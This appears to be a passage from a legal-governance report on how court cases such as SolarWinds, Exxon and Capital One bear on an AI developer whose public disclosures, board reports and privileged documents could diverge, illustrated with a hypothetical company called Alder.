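Two American cases show how courts have treated discrepancies between a company's internal and external accounts. In 2020, it emerged that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network management software. Thousands of customers, including US government agencies, had installed the updates. In October 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown.

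The SEC relied mainly on the contrast between SolarWinds' public Security Statement and its internal records. The statement, published on the company's website, described strict limits on employees' access to its systems and strong password rules. The SEC alleged that internal presentations, assessments and messages from the same years described serious failings in both.

In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of *SEC v. SolarWinds Corp.* but let the fraud claims over the Security Statement proceed. He ruled that the SEC had adequately alleged that the statements about access and passwords were false and that Brown knew it. He dismissed the claims about press releases and blog posts because general praise of the company's security was too vague to mislead anyone. He also found that the company had warned investors clearly enough, before the attack, that hackers could break in,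 and that the SEC's complaints about how it first reported the attack relied on hindsight.

SolarWinds argued that it had written the Security Statement for customers, but the judge reasoned that investors could read it too. Investors can also read a developer's transparency report, so a false statement in it could become part of a securities case.

The case ended without a trial. In July 2025, the parties told the court they had agreed in principle to settle. On 20 November, the SEC dropped the case with prejudice, which means it can't bring the case again. The SEC's notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), describes the dismissal as an exercise of discretion that does not necessarily reflect the agency's position on other cases. *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025), an alert from the law firm McGuireWoods, observes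 that the agreement to dismiss does not explain what had changed since July. No court decided whether the Security Statement was false, because the 2024 ruling came at a stage when the judge has to assume that the allegations are true.

### Exxon's two carbon costs

New York took Exxon Mobil to trial and lost. Justice Barry Ostrager's decision of December 2019 is attached to a letter from one of Exxon's lawyers, Anderson (2020), in *Exxon Mobil Corp. v. Healey*. Exxon used two figures for the future cost of climate policies. The first, a "proxy cost of carbon", represented the effect of all such policies on demand for oil and gas. Exxon had published it in its annual energy forecast for several years, but gave values for only two future dates, about $60 per ton of emissions in developed countries by 2030 and $80 by 2040. For the second, planners estimated the greenhouse gas costs that a particular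 project would itself incur. These were generally lower, because they covered only the rules that applied to that project. In Alberta, for instance, planners used the province's actual law, which taxed only part of a project's emissions.

New York argued that Exxon told shareholders one number while using another to make decisions, according to E&E News' *N.Y. loses ’round one,’ but fight against Big Oil isn't over*. The state's complaint called Exxon's account of its planning a "Potemkin village". Under the state's main securities law, the attorney general did not have to prove that Exxon intended to deceive anyone or that any investor had relied on its statements.

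The judge still found no material misrepresentation. Separate teams had produced the two figures for different purposes. Exxon's 2014 report on climate risk mentioned both, stating that business units had to include greenhouse gas costs "where appropriate". It disclosed that the company did not publish the economic basis of its investment decisions. The judge also thought no reasonable investor would trade shares on guesses about regulatory costs 20 or 30 years away, and no investor testified to having been misled.

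The state's reading had some support. A companion report described the $80 proxy cost and, a few lines later, referred to "this GHG cost". Some employees wrote of "GHG proxy costs", and Exxon's chief executive told shareholders in 2016 that the price of carbon went into all of its economic models. The judge was not surprised that deliberately separated teams used different words, and he believed every Exxon employee who testified. A court might not give the same benefit of the doubt to a company with less convincing witnesses.

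Although Exxon won, it had to produce millions of pages and dozens of witnesses over three and a half years, and the trial made public scores of its confidential models and memos, many about projects it had not pursued. Exxon might have avoided much of this with one plain sentence in 2014 explaining that project costs were usually lower than the proxy cost.

### When a difference is misleading

Exxon's figures measured different things, and its reports mentioned that both existed. In SolarWinds, the public and internal documents allegedly gave conflicting accounts of the same controls in the same period, so one had to be wrong. It also mattered that Exxon was making projections about distant regulation, while SolarWinds was making specific claims about its existing practices.

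Alder's auditor found that the company calls cyberattacks a serious risk in its board report but reports no catastrophic risk in its transparency report. That difference resembles Exxon, as long as the public text explains that the state definition of catastrophic risk excludes attacks a person directs. The auditor also found ratings of "low" and "very low" for sabotage, which resemble SolarWinds because they are two answers to the same question. Alder's claim that contractors lose access when their projects end would have been even closer to SolarWinds if Alder had published it, because the claim describes a working safeguard and a system log contradicts it.

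Vague wording offers some legal protection, as SolarWinds' press releases show, but it would be a poor strategy for a developer. New York requires frameworks to describe the company's practices in detail, and the Code requires evidence. A court might never find "We take monitoring seriously" misleading, but the statement would meet neither requirement.

Developers shouldn't rely too heavily on Exxon's victory. One trial judge decided the case, based on what a reasonable investor would find important. The usual test, given in Anderson's copy of the decision, is whether a fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. SB 53 does not define "materially", and the readers of disclosures under it include emergency planners and people who could be hurt. An investor might ignore a small chance of an epidemic that would hardly affect next year's profits, but an emergency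 planner would not.

### Investors and the Federal Trade Commission

Investors became a much more important audience in October 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company tells investors its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warnings run to 93 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing.

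Two months earlier, Anthropic's Risk Report had rated the risk from misaligned models as low. The documents are compatible because the filing warns about what could happen and the Risk Report estimates how likely it is with current models. But an investor who reads only the filing cannot tell whether the company considers the danger likely, and the filing's language may surprise a director who has read only the Risk Report. The bridging table described earlier should therefore include securities filings.

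A long list of warnings protects a company against complaints that it hid a risk, but it does much less if the risk has already materialised. In 2021, a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, over such a case (*In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation*). Google staff had discovered that a software fault exposed the private data of its social network's users, and executives had been warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators. Alphabet then told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. If Alder warns investors that monitoring "could fail" when its directors already know that a third of the alarms go unread, it risks the same complaint.

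Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company and its directors personally over a material misstatement or omission in the registration statement, the document the company files to sell the shares. They don't have to prove intent to deceive. A director can escape liability by showing that, after a reasonable investigation, they had good grounds to believe the statement was true, but a director who had read the opposite in a board report could not show that. Damages can far exceed the state penalties. If Alder sold 50 million shares at $40 and the price fell to $30 when the truth came out, buyers could claim up to $500 million, less any part of the fall that Alder could show had other causes.

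The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might also read board papers. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the FTC sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and disclosed that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

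The FTC is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices, so it does not need a frontier AI law to compare what a company told its customers with what the company knew. A chatbot's users are consumers, and a claim that it has strong safeguards may help persuade them to pay for it. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can seek an order governing the company's future conduct, and the company faces penalties if it breaks that order.

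### What lawyers can keep confidential

Much of what a company writes is open to discovery if someone sues it. The main exception is attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege covers what an employee tells the company's lawyer but not the underlying facts. An engineer can refuse to reveal what she told the lawyer about the monitoring system, but she can't refuse to say how many alarms it raised. The work-product rule also protects documents prepared because of an expected lawsuit. A quarterly risk report rarely qualifies for either protection, because the company would write it even if it didn't need legal advice or expect a lawsuit.

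A company may have to give a report to people suing it even if its lawyers commissioned the report. After hackers stole customers' data from the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's outside law firm commissioned a report on the breach from the security company Mandiant. In *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2020), the court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for the same kind of work, and would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit. It had also given the report to its directors, about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants.

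Directors can read legal advice to the company without ending the privilege, since they act for the client. But most American courts hold that a company that voluntarily gives a privileged document to an authority can no longer withhold it from other opponents. A base report whose text goes to the AI Office is therefore a poor place for legal advice.

Privilege is also narrower in Europe. In *Akzo Nobel Chemicals v Commission* (2010), the EU's highest court held that in the Commission's competition investigations, privilege covers only communications with independent lawyers entitled to practise in the European Economic Area, not those with in-house lawyers. If the same rule applies to the AI Act, a memo by Alder's general counsel could be privileged in a California lawsuit but available to the AI Office.

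Companies may respond by writing less. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed lawyers, investigators and insurers who deal with data breaches. They found that lawyers often told investigators to leave recommendations out of their reports, or to write no final report at all, and restricted who inside the company could see the findings. The same habit would be dangerous at an AI developer such as Alder, whose directors might hear that "counsel is reviewing a monitoring issue" when they need to know that staff can read only 400 of 600 alarms.

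Secrecy can also weaken the company's defence. To rely on SB 53's good-faith exception, Alder would have to show what it believed and why. A company generally can't use part of a privileged discussion to prove its good faith while withholding the rest. Directors accused of breaching their duty of oversight also have a weaker defence if no usable record shows they discussed the risk.

Still, people who write candidly need some protection. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders feared the SEC's approach would "weaponize" honest internal risk assessments and discourage security chiefs from documenting weaknesses. Brown, SolarWinds' CISO, was a defendant, so security chiefs had reason to fear being sued personally. An engineer's first draft may also contain a wrong guess, which a hostile lawyer could quote years later as if it were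 a finding.

Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can send analyses of their own errors to specialist organisations with strong protection against use in lawsuits, but patients' medical records stay available to the courts. Lawmakers could adopt a similar compromise for frontier AI, protecting a developer's candid analysis of an incident while leaving logs and test results open. The frontier AI laws in California and New York have no such provision.

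Until they do, Alder can separate the two itself. Engineers write the findings in the base report, mark early drafts as provisional and record why any conclusion changed. A lawyer writes a separate memo on the legal questions, such as whether the contractors' open accounts broke a promise in Alder's framework. Directors receive both documents. If Alder expects a lawsuit or receives a subpoena, it must stop deleting old drafts.
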